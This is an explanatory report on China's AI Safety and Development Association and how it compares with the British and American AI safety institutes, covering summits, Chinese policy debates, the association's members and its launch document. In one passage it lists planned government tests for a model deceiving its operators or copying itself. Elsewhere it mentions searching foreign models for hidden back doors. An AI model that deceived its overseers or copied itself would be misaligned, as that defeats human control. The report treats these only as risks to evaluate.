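# Why China launched an AI safety association instead of a government AI safety institute

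## What an AI safety institute is, and what China had when the first ones opened

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and works with similar bodies abroad. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the first international summit on AI safety, and within a year five other jurisdictions had set up similar bodies. China had not, although Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and a Chinese vice minister of science and technology had led a delegation to that summit, where China signed the joint declaration. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they present as China's counterpart to the institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing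 organisations and does not test models itself.

Whether such a network counts as an AI safety institute depends on how much of the original model one takes to be essential.

### The model of November 2023

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate official expertise on the most advanced models, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the safety institute model to this sequence. It groups the British and American institutes with Japan's, which dates from February 2024, because all three are part of government, rely on technical staff, focus on the safety of advanced models and have no regulatory powers. The British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American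 one had $10 million and around a dozen staff inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department.

AI safety institutes do three kinds of work: testing models, research and standards, and international cooperation. Lists of these functions differ slightly. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves), foundational research and information exchange. Araujo and colleagues list research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three.

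British ministers planned tests in four areas:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acquiring weapons
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's own safeguards
- signs that people could lose control of a system, for instance because it deceives its operators or copies itself

They gave two reasons for doing this inside government. Most testing of the leading models took place within the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that involve national security also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. But ministers decided that the institute would not certify any model as safe or have any say over releases.

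Research was meant to improve the tests and find safer ways of building AI. The British institute has worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American institute focused more on standards, and in July 2024 it drafted guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Japan's institute said it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' tests.

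The institutes cooperated with companies and academics as well as foreign governments. The British institute, for example, housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The institutes cannot order a company to hand over a model, so they need its consent. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes get it, because a company that refused might expect compulsory rules later. Official status may also have helped them get sensitive information from other agencies. A university consortium has neither advantage by default, which is a large part of why it matters whether the Chinese association is called an equivalent.

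The label "AI safety institute" was used loosely from the start. The European Union's AI Office acts as an institute internationally but also regulates the European market. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Canada, France and India also assembled theirs from existing institutions. So being a network does not by itself set China's association apart. Its unclear tie to government and lack of any testing role are more important differences.

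### What the two bodies are called now

Both founding institutes have since been renamed. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The announcement, quoted by the technology news site eWeek, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been on the list of things to test in 2023, so the scope narrowed. The core work continued, and the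 institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026 the government moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The American body has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the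 federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The timing suggests that the order prompted the second change.

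The center's work has changed along with its name. NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also lists assessing "adversary" systems, including searching for hidden back doors, and defending American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The center recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, described a center with no permanent head that had stopped publishing its research and had about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

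Observers in Beijing in late 2023 saw two governments founding institutes for "safety". Today one is an institute for security, and the other is a center for innovation and standards that treats Chinese models with suspicion. This change matters for any comparison with China.

### The summits and the international network

The institutes developed alongside a series of international meetings on AI. Governments used the first two meetings to announce new institutes and plan links between them.

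| Summit | Date | Bearing on the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | 1–2 November 2023 | Launch of the British and American institutes |
| AI Seoul Summit, South Korea | May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agree to build a network of institutes |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | The Chinese association holds its launch event alongside |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | First summit of the series in a developing country |

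The AI summits dropped "safety" from their title after the first meeting. Araujo and colleagues link France's choice of "Action" to its greater interest in innovation, and they guessed in 2024 that a second wave of institutes might follow with the same emphasis.

The Seoul agreement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which member bodies share research and run joint tests. The US Commerce Department hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists Germany and Italy as signatories to the Seoul Declaration, though they got no separate seats in the network, and does not list Kenya, which did get a seat.

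China had sent delegates to both summits, but it neither signed in Seoul nor joined the network, though some individual Chinese experts took part in the San Francisco meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collects observers' private guesses about the reasons without settling on one. China's bureaucracy may have been slow or had no precedent for such a body, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

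### Anquan, and the pairing of development with security

Chinese and Western bodies are hard to compare partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It is the second half of the terms for national security (*guojia anquan*) and cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*). At the AI summits, speakers of Chinese use it for what English speakers call AI safety, roughly the prevention of serious harm from advanced models. In a domestic policy document, the same word may refer to leaked data, attacks on a computer system or content that the authorities regard as a threat to the state.

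Singer and colleagues found some Chinese evaluations that check whether a model's output could damage the national image, and others that check whether it would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Both kinds can fairly be called tests of AI *anquan*, so readers of a report that China does a great deal of "AI safety testing" learn little unless they know what the testers looked for. The British change from "safety" to "security" made headlines in English, but Chinese uses the same word for both.

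Officials in China also seldom use *anquan* alone. One of the central themes of Xi Jinping, the country's leader, is balancing development and security, where "development" means economic and technological growth. The association's Chinese name, *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo* (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络), follows this formula and literally means "China AI Development and Security Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "research network" with "association". A reader who knows only the English name could take the body for a safety organisation that also works on development, while the Chinese order suggests something closer to the reverse. The order is weak evidence of the body's priorities, though, because it is a set phrase that officials apply to many subjects. DigiChina found it unsurprising that a Chinese institution would receive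 both tasks.

### The Chinese bodies already at work

China had already taken positions on AI governance when the British and American institutes opened. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in its 2017 AI development plan that the country would take an active part in global AI governance, and the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative days before the Bletchley summit. The organisations below come up repeatedly in the Chinese story.

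- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, with the leading role in binding rules for AI services open to the public.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's technical think tank, and it published a framework for AI *anquan* as early as 2018.
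- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning commission, responsible for economic strategy and large investment programmes.
- TC260 is the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including standards for AI.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research laboratory that both develops and tests AI models.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute with government backing.

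CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI later joined the association, and all three have run their own safety evaluations. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these tests is sometimes hard for outsiders to judge.

### How policies spread from one government to another

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others will choose it. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's study of how antismoking rules spread among American cities, identifies four ways this happens: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Any of the four can lead a government to found a new institute, so the founding alone does not show which was at work.

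Learning means that a government adopts a policy because it finds the results elsewhere convincing. Japan's plan to adopt tests from foreign institutes fits this, since it suggests that officials in Tokyo thought the existing work was worth using.

A government is competing when it acts to avoid losing ground to others. British ministers said openly that their institute would make the UK a global hub for safety research. A rival government would be competing if it founded an institute to keep its researchers at home or to keep a say over technical standards.

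A government is imitating when it copies the form of a respected country's institution without much regard to what the institution achieves. Singapore may have done this when it designated its Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute in 2024. Araujo and colleagues could not establish whether the centre had become a body like the British one. An imitating government would give an existing organisation a new title, but a government with little money and a real interest in testing might do the same.

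Coercion covers outside pressure, from conditions on aid or trade to direct orders. Nobody has forced a country to found an AI safety institute, and the closest thing to coercion is the attraction of joining the international network. DigiChina judged that China was kept out of important technical discussions at least partly because it had no institute. If that is right, not having one put China at a disadvantage, and other governments had some power over how large that disadvantage was.

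## How China came to launch an association, November 2023 to February 2025

Fifteen months passed between the Bletchley summit and the launch in Paris. Speeches, party documents and the founding of local bodies have firm dates, but outsiders know about discussions inside the government mostly through rumour. Singer and colleagues give the fullest account, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, though they hedge about the choices officials made.

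### From Bletchley to the June panel

For seven months after signing the Bletchley declaration, China gave no public sign that it wanted an institute of its own. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, as Sheehan (2024) pointed out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would cut China out of international rule-making, and that alone was reason enough to attend the summit. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. That position did not require a new institute, since a government could leave the matter to its existing agencies.

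Singer and colleagues trace the first indication that China might found an AI safety institute to June 2024, at the annual conference of the research institute BAAI. During a panel on AI safety with Chinese and Western speakers, several Chinese panellists responded to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. The panel showed that some Chinese researchers supported the idea, but not that any official was considering it.

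More prominent people soon took up the idea. At a conference in July 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, called for China to set up an institute and join the growing network of them. Yao and Zhang both run institutes at Tsinghua University, and Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country. Elmgren and Guest reported their proposal in November 2024 in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* It is the best-documented proposal for a Chinese institute because Yao and Zhang made it in public under their own names.

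On 19 June 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on the social media platform X and called it "complementary" to the foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs). In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the institutes, Elmgren and Guest (2024) doubted that the network mattered much, because its homepage only linked to work that the listed members had already done and the site existed only in English. They also judged that it lacked the foreign institutes' close connection to government. The association's own website was also only in English when it went up eight months after Zeng's announcement.

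### The Third Plenum decision

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years to set economic and social policy. The decision it adopted has one clause on supervising AI. In the official English translation, the party wants to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The clause does not specify which risks the party had in mind or which agency would deal with them.

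Observers therefore used the surrounding text to interpret the clause. It is in a long section on national security, under public security governance. That part also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats, and the clause comes directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. Sheehan concluded that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that it did not mean politically unwelcome output from chatbots, which the decision mentions briefly elsewhere. The distinction matters because *anquan* in a party document could easily have meant censorship.

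The party's later explanations were less clear. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", but not catastrophic risks from advanced models. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, came much closer to the Western idea of AI safety. It called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of large general-purpose models. Sheehan gave this article some weight. Singer and colleagues add that its author was a senior official in Jiangsu province, and a provincial official is a less reliable guide to the central leadership's intent. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI noted in *AI Policy in China* that Xi Jinping and other members of the party's top body co-edited the official study materials on the decision.

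Most observers agreed that the clause was important and vague. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) said that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda, in a document with few specifics. Singer and colleagues write that some people took the clause as a sign that the leadership might now prioritize the safety of the most advanced models, though it did not necessarily mean China planned an institute.

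Read literally, the clause calls for regulation, and the first institutes have no regulatory powers. The Chinese government could carry out the clause entirely through regulators, standards and emergency plans.

Much of the follow-up took that route. On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, discussed what the decision meant for the internet regulator's work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang's remarks on AI safety covered standards for testing and emergency response, and preventing misuse such as leaks of personal information. Ng reported that a senior official of the National People's Congress, the legislature, seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials over an immediate national AI law. In late February 2025 a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, and Xi placed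 AI safety under public security at a meeting of the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes both steps as building on the plenum decision.

### Rumours and rival bodies

Accounts differ on when rumours of an official Chinese institute began. Singer and colleagues say they started to spread in the months after the plenum, but Sheehan wrote on 27 August 2024 that they had circulated throughout the year. Sheehan was writing at the time, so the rumours probably began before the plenum and became more common after it. According to the rumours, important people and institutions in Chinese AI were pressing for an institute, and the government was seriously considering one. The government had said nothing officially.

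Sheehan thought that China was unlikely to copy the British or American structure. Several parts of the state were competing for leadership on AI, and a new body would need wide agreement among them. Singer and colleagues, looking back, write that the people involved "seemed to be debating" what form the institute would take, who would lead it and who would belong to it. Several groups meanwhile appeared to be bidding for the role. Their names are easy to confuse:

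| Body | First public appearance | Known backers | Relation to the later association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Network | 19 June 2024 | Zeng Yi | No formal link known |
| Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory | 8 July 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a city testing and certification centre, with support from two city agencies | Not a member, though Shanghai AI Laboratory is |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 3 September 2024 | Several Beijing city bureaus; Zeng Yi is director | Not a member, though Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is |
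| Website of a "China AI Development and Safety Network" | September 2024 | None named | Same Chinese name |

The Shanghai laboratory said it would research safety standards, develop technical tools for governance and support the growth of the AI industry. The Beijing institute was reportedly working on a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI, and on a "Safe AI Foundation Model". Its deputy director, Wei Kai, runs the AI research institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, so the Beijing institute had a link to a central ministry as well as to the city.

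The Beijing institute already existed in autumn 2024, so the accounts that date it to February 2025 are wrong. In a newsletter that autumn, Concordia AI reported that the institute was founded on 3 September 2024 and listed a technical paper of 3 October with the institute among its authors' affiliations. Elmgren and Guest write that the institute also hosted a meeting with the British AI Safety Institute that October.

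Elmgren and Guest believed that both cities were seeking the national role, though their evidence is mostly circumstantial. The Beijing body's Chinese name translates more directly as "laboratory", but it calls itself an institute in English and shortens its name to "Beijing-AISI", which suggests that it wanted foreigners to see it as a counterpart to their own AI safety institutes. They also suspected similar manoeuvring within the party and government over where a national institute would have its facilities, who would staff it and what it would aim to do, but wrote only that this "may be happening".

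If Beijing and Shanghai were competing, neither city's new institute won. The association launched in February 2025 had eight members, and DigiChina noted that neither institute was among them. Their parent organisations and leading people were included, however. Singer and colleagues think the coalition helped the government by sparing it from choosing one winner. That motive is plausible, but they infer it from the result, which may also have come about because nobody had the authority to choose.

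### A name without an organisation

In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. The association, which launched in Paris five months later, has the same name in Chinese. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, first captured a website with that Chinese name in September 2024 too. DigiChina found no person or organisation named on the site.

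The name had therefore been in circulation since September 2024, along with the idea of a network that would deal with development as well as safety, which is the form China eventually chose. The French and Indian networks could not have been the model for it, because Singer and colleagues date the announcements of both to January 2025, four months after the Chinese name appeared.

The slide does not show that the government had approved anything. Zeng, who had announced one network in June and become head of a city institute in September, may have been presenting a plan, a hope or a bid. However, Singer and colleagues count Zeng among the people who helped build the association.

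An announcement seemed close for the rest of the year. Singer and colleagues mention but do not describe several indications that an official national institute would emerge, "perhaps imminently". In late October and early November, Chinese and foreign policy experts in Beijing said that China had still not announced one, according to DigiChina. Elmgren and Guest published their article later in November, in the week of the San Francisco meeting, and a commenter wrote below it that the institute already existed and linked to a website.

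Elmgren and Guest thought it still plausible that China would found a single official counterpart. They expected it to draw on organisations already doing the work, perhaps by "stitching together a consortium", and named Yao as a natural choice to lead it. Both guesses came close. Yao was one of the main speakers in Paris, although nobody named a director.

Meanwhile, existing agencies kept expanding their safety work without relying on a national institute. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up a technical committee on AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance. On 24 December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT.

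### The launch in Paris

The association became public a few days before its launch. The organisers of the Paris AI Action Summit listed its event as an official side event and labelled the association the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute. DigiChina wrote about it on 6 February 2025, having found its website and only a few mentions on Chinese social media. The Chinese government had not announced it.

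The event took place on 11 February, the second day of the summit. The association was the formal host, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (led by Xue Lan) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (led by Yao) organised the day. Accounts of the theme differ. The Institute for AI International Governance's report, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), calls it "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Singer and colleagues give the title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which closely matches the title of a document that the association presented there. The second title sounds much more like the launch of a safety institute than the first.

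The organisers counted more than 60 experts, over 150 registrations and an online audience of more than 140,000. Xue chaired. Besides Yao, the Chinese speakers included the head of a laboratory under the industry ministry and a vice president of CAICT. Tegmark, whose remarks had prompted the enthusiasm at the BAAI panel eight months earlier, argued for testing powerful systems before their release. The English name was still unsettled, with the organisers' report using "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph.

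Xue said the association would help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 by bringing together the country's expertise and representing China in talks with foreign institutes. In the organisers' summary, Xue did not connect the association with the Third Plenum's call for a supervision system. This is consistent with others already carrying out that call at home, and it suggests that the founders saw the association as part of China's foreign policy on AI.

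The organisers said the member institutions had founded the association "under the support of the Chinese government". Concordia AI reported that public endorsement by government representatives was still pending, although Chinese state media covered the launch extensively. The government had an obvious opportunity to endorse it at the summit, which Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative. He was much more senior than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang spoke about China's commitment to international cooperation and referred to the 2023 initiative.

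Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events in Paris, described the Chinese delegation as low-key and the association as a loose network without a secretariat. The author suspected that this form reflected a lack of unified leadership on AI safety among Chinese research institutions, and that the government either had not fully decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. This is one attendee's impression, but it is consistent with the missing endorsement. Singer and colleagues still find the founders' claim of official support credible, and the members are so prominent that they are unlikely to have acted without permission.

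### What the record does not show

Nobody outside the government has established who approved the association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been the NDRC, China's planning commission, because it had recently taken a larger role in AI governance. It could also have been the industry ministry, which oversees two of the eight members, or the foreign ministry, which published the initiative that Xue cited in Paris. But those links would exist whichever body approved the association, so they are weak evidence.

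The date of the decision is also unknown. If Zeng's slide described a plan that officials had already accepted, they made the main choice by September 2024 and spent the next five months on membership and timing. If the slide was one bid among several, the decision could have come as late as January 2025, with the Paris summit as the deadline. Beijing and Shanghai still appeared to be competing in November, which is slight evidence for the later date, although the competitors may not have known that a decision had already been made.

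It is also unclear whether anyone formally proposed a government institute and had it turned down. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for a Chinese institute, but Elmgren and Guest do not say whether Yao and Zhang wanted a new state agency. Sheehan reported rumours that the government was considering an institute, without details of which ministry had proposed it or what it would have looked like. No published account describes a draft plan, a meeting that discussed one or an official who refused it. China's leaders may have rejected a government institute or, as Geopolitechs suspected after Paris, put off the decision. It is also possible that no ministry ever asked them for one.

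## What the association is and what it has done

The association's eight founding members kept their own names, leaders and projects when it launched.

| Founding member | Kind of organisation |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing, and the association's contact address |
| Peking University | University in Beijing |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute |
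| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Research institute with government backing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that builds and tests models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute led by Andrew Yao |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank of the industry ministry |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under the industry ministry |

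The first published lists of founders differed slightly. The organisers of the Paris launch named the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ended their list with "etc.", while DigiChina found that the association's website listed the academy's Institute of Automation rather than the whole academy. In July 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, still listed the same eight founders and mentioned no new members.

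Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member, because it has little connection to AI. CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and says it provides testing services for the military industry. They suggest that CCID might handle administration for the association, as it seems to do for industry bodies, or that it might represent the development side of AI in a group full of safety researchers. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

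The association has no companies or regulators as members, which leaves out the internet regulator and the developers whose models a safety institute would want to test.

### The people who speak for it

The association still has no known director. In February 2025, DigiChina counted ten "experts" on the association's website, which did not explain their roles. A smaller group does most of the public speaking.

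Andrew Yao gives the association its scientific standing. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts sign joint warnings about extreme risks. At a Shanghai conference in 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

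Xue Lan, who chaired the Paris launch, is a policy scholar and an adviser to the State Council. He led the science ministry's expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has been the association's most prominent spokesperson, though Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on its website.

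The other well-known figures come from member institutions outside Tsinghua:

- Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and is known for the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should advance in proportion to capability.
- Zeng Yi, of the Institute of Automation, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
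- Wei Kai runs the AI research institute at CAICT.

Zeng and Wei also run the Beijing institute that stayed outside the association.

The association is centred on Tsinghua University. Its address and telephone number are both there, and Yao, Xue and Fu all lead institutes at the university. Singer and colleagues think these three could form part of a secretariat if the association sets one up. They also say a university could take on work that a ministry does elsewhere, because Chinese leaders often get policy ideas from academics and the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials. Tsinghua also has unusually strong foreign ties. Xue is dean of its Schwarzman Scholars programme, in which about 80 percent of the students come from outside China.

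These people are a minority in Chinese AI policy, which focuses on growth and competitiveness. Several of them have warned about catastrophic risks for years, often to foreign audiences, and Singer and colleagues believe their concern is genuine. But the officials who supported the association may not have been as worried as the scientists who lead it.

### Two names, and a third in English

Singer and colleagues think the founders may have put safety first in the English name to emphasise it to foreigners, and development first in the Chinese name for readers at home. They also suggest that the founders chose the word "association" because foreigners might have confused a Chinese "network" with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

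The association's English name took time to settle, but its Chinese name has not changed. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, called it the "AI Safety and Development Network", which puts "Safety" first, as the English name does, but uses "Network", as the Chinese name does. When the members issued a bilingual document in July 2025, the Chinese text said "network" and the English text said "association". The website's address contains "aisi", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, although neither name includes the word "institute".

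Fu also gave the fullest public explanation of why China chose this form. At a forum in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day before the launch, she was asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she answered that China did have an equivalent, and that many government departments, institutions and companies were already working on AI safety. She said a network would let all of them take part, share knowledge and talk to foreign counterparts. No companies or government departments belong to the association, so its membership does not quite fit her explanation, but her answer does make sense as a reason not to put one organisation in charge.

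### What government support means

The founders have said from the beginning that the government supports the association, but nobody has published the terms of that support. Fu wrote in her article that it was "established with government support", but she had left the foreign ministry by then. The organisers who made the same claim in Paris were members of the association themselves.

On 26 July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the NDRC, China's planning commission, told a Shanghai audience that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference, describes his statement as the first public confirmation by an official.

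This makes it hard to argue that the association is a private venture by well-connected professors, but it is weaker evidence of who in the government is responsible. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the planning commission was the sponsor, and Huo's appearance fits that guess. However, Huo runs one centre at the commission and could have been describing someone else's decision.

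"Support" could mean permission, money or an instruction to represent the country. The government has published no founding decree or charter that would show which. DigiChina pointed out that all eight members are subject to state supervision, so state institutions would be behind the association in any case. The vagueness may also suit officials, because the association can speak for China at a conference without any ministry having to act on what it says.

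### Compared with the British institute

The two bodies differ most in what they have to work with.

| | British institute | Chinese association |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 full-time, according to Singer and colleagues | No dedicated staff reported |
| Budget | £50 million a year, according to Singer and colleagues | No budget of its own reported |
| Model testing | Tests leading models with the developers' consent | None of its own, though some members test models |
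| Legal status | Part of government, without regulatory powers | Coalition of separate institutions, with no published founding act |

The £100 million that Araujo and colleagues reported for the British institute was meant to last until 2030, whereas the £50 million is an annual figure. At £50 million a year, the £100 million would have run out in two years, so the two cannot be the same budget. The £50 million probably reflects a later and much higher level of funding, although Singer and colleagues write as if the institute had it from the start.

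The gap is large on either figure. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at the association. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, reported the same that autumn. It is based largely on its authors' earlier paper, so it is not an independent check. The association also still had no Chinese-language website, which is strange for a body that hopes to influence policy in China.

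The association's members have their own staff and money, and some of them test models. CAICT, for example, announced a new round of safety assessments in 2026 and invited companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. That programme belongs to CAICT, not the association. A British minister can ask the institute to test a model, but the association would have to ask one of its members.

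### The launch document

At the Paris event the association presented a short document in Chinese and English, the "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Singer and colleagues reprinted both versions. It makes six proposals:

1. A global framework for governing AI safety, with the United Nations as the central platform and safety institutes leading discussion of common risks. The international community should also be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
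2. Cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups.
3. Cooperation on the most serious risks. Scientists and governments should agree on red lines and set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and countries should spend more on safety research.
4. More sharing of information about standards, regulation and technology among research institutions, companies and governments.
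5. Joint technical work, including international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
6. Help for developing countries from the leading AI countries, through infrastructure, training and shared platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal, for early-warning thresholds, comes closest to the concerns behind the British institute. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, that should prompt alarm and action when a model reaches it. For instance, developers might agree that a model crosses a threshold when it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The document contains no such examples and does not specify who would measure a model's capabilities or what would happen after a warning.

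The Chinese version is weaker on this point. It calls for early warning (*yujing*, 预警) about systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks, but doesn't mention thresholds. An official could satisfy the Chinese text by issuing a general alert, while the English text calls for thresholds set in advance. The difference may be due to loose translation, but it matters to anyone quoting the English as evidence of Chinese policy.

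The Chinese and English introductions also differ slightly in the bodies they say countries have set up. The Chinese one includes safety institutes and "safety research networks" among them, and the English one includes institutes and "associations". In each language the drafters used the noun from their organisation's name, and so presented the organisation as one of the usual types.

The sixth proposal has no equivalent in the original British plans. It follows a theme of Chinese diplomacy. In July 2024, China led a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries supported. All six proposals concern what governments, scientists and companies around the world should do together. The association does not promise to test anything, and no proposal applies specifically to Chinese developers.

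### The Shanghai plenary of July 2025

The association did little in public for five months after Paris. Its next major event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, which China holds in Shanghai every summer with strong political backing.

It was the first time one of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI. The speakers included Yao and three foreign computer scientists who have also won the Turing Award: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. At the event, Huo confirmed the government's support, and Shanghai's executive vice mayor also spoke.

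Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, an industry ministry think tank, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese scientists had given similar warnings before, but Concordia AI thought Yu's mattered more because CAICT evaluates models, advises the government and helps set standards. The association had given Yu a prominent occasion to talk about a risk that Chinese evaluators had mostly neglected.

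Panels also covered the risks of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision, and ways to verify compliance with international agreements. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. Across the whole programme, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance that year, up only slightly from 15 the year before.

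### The industry commitments

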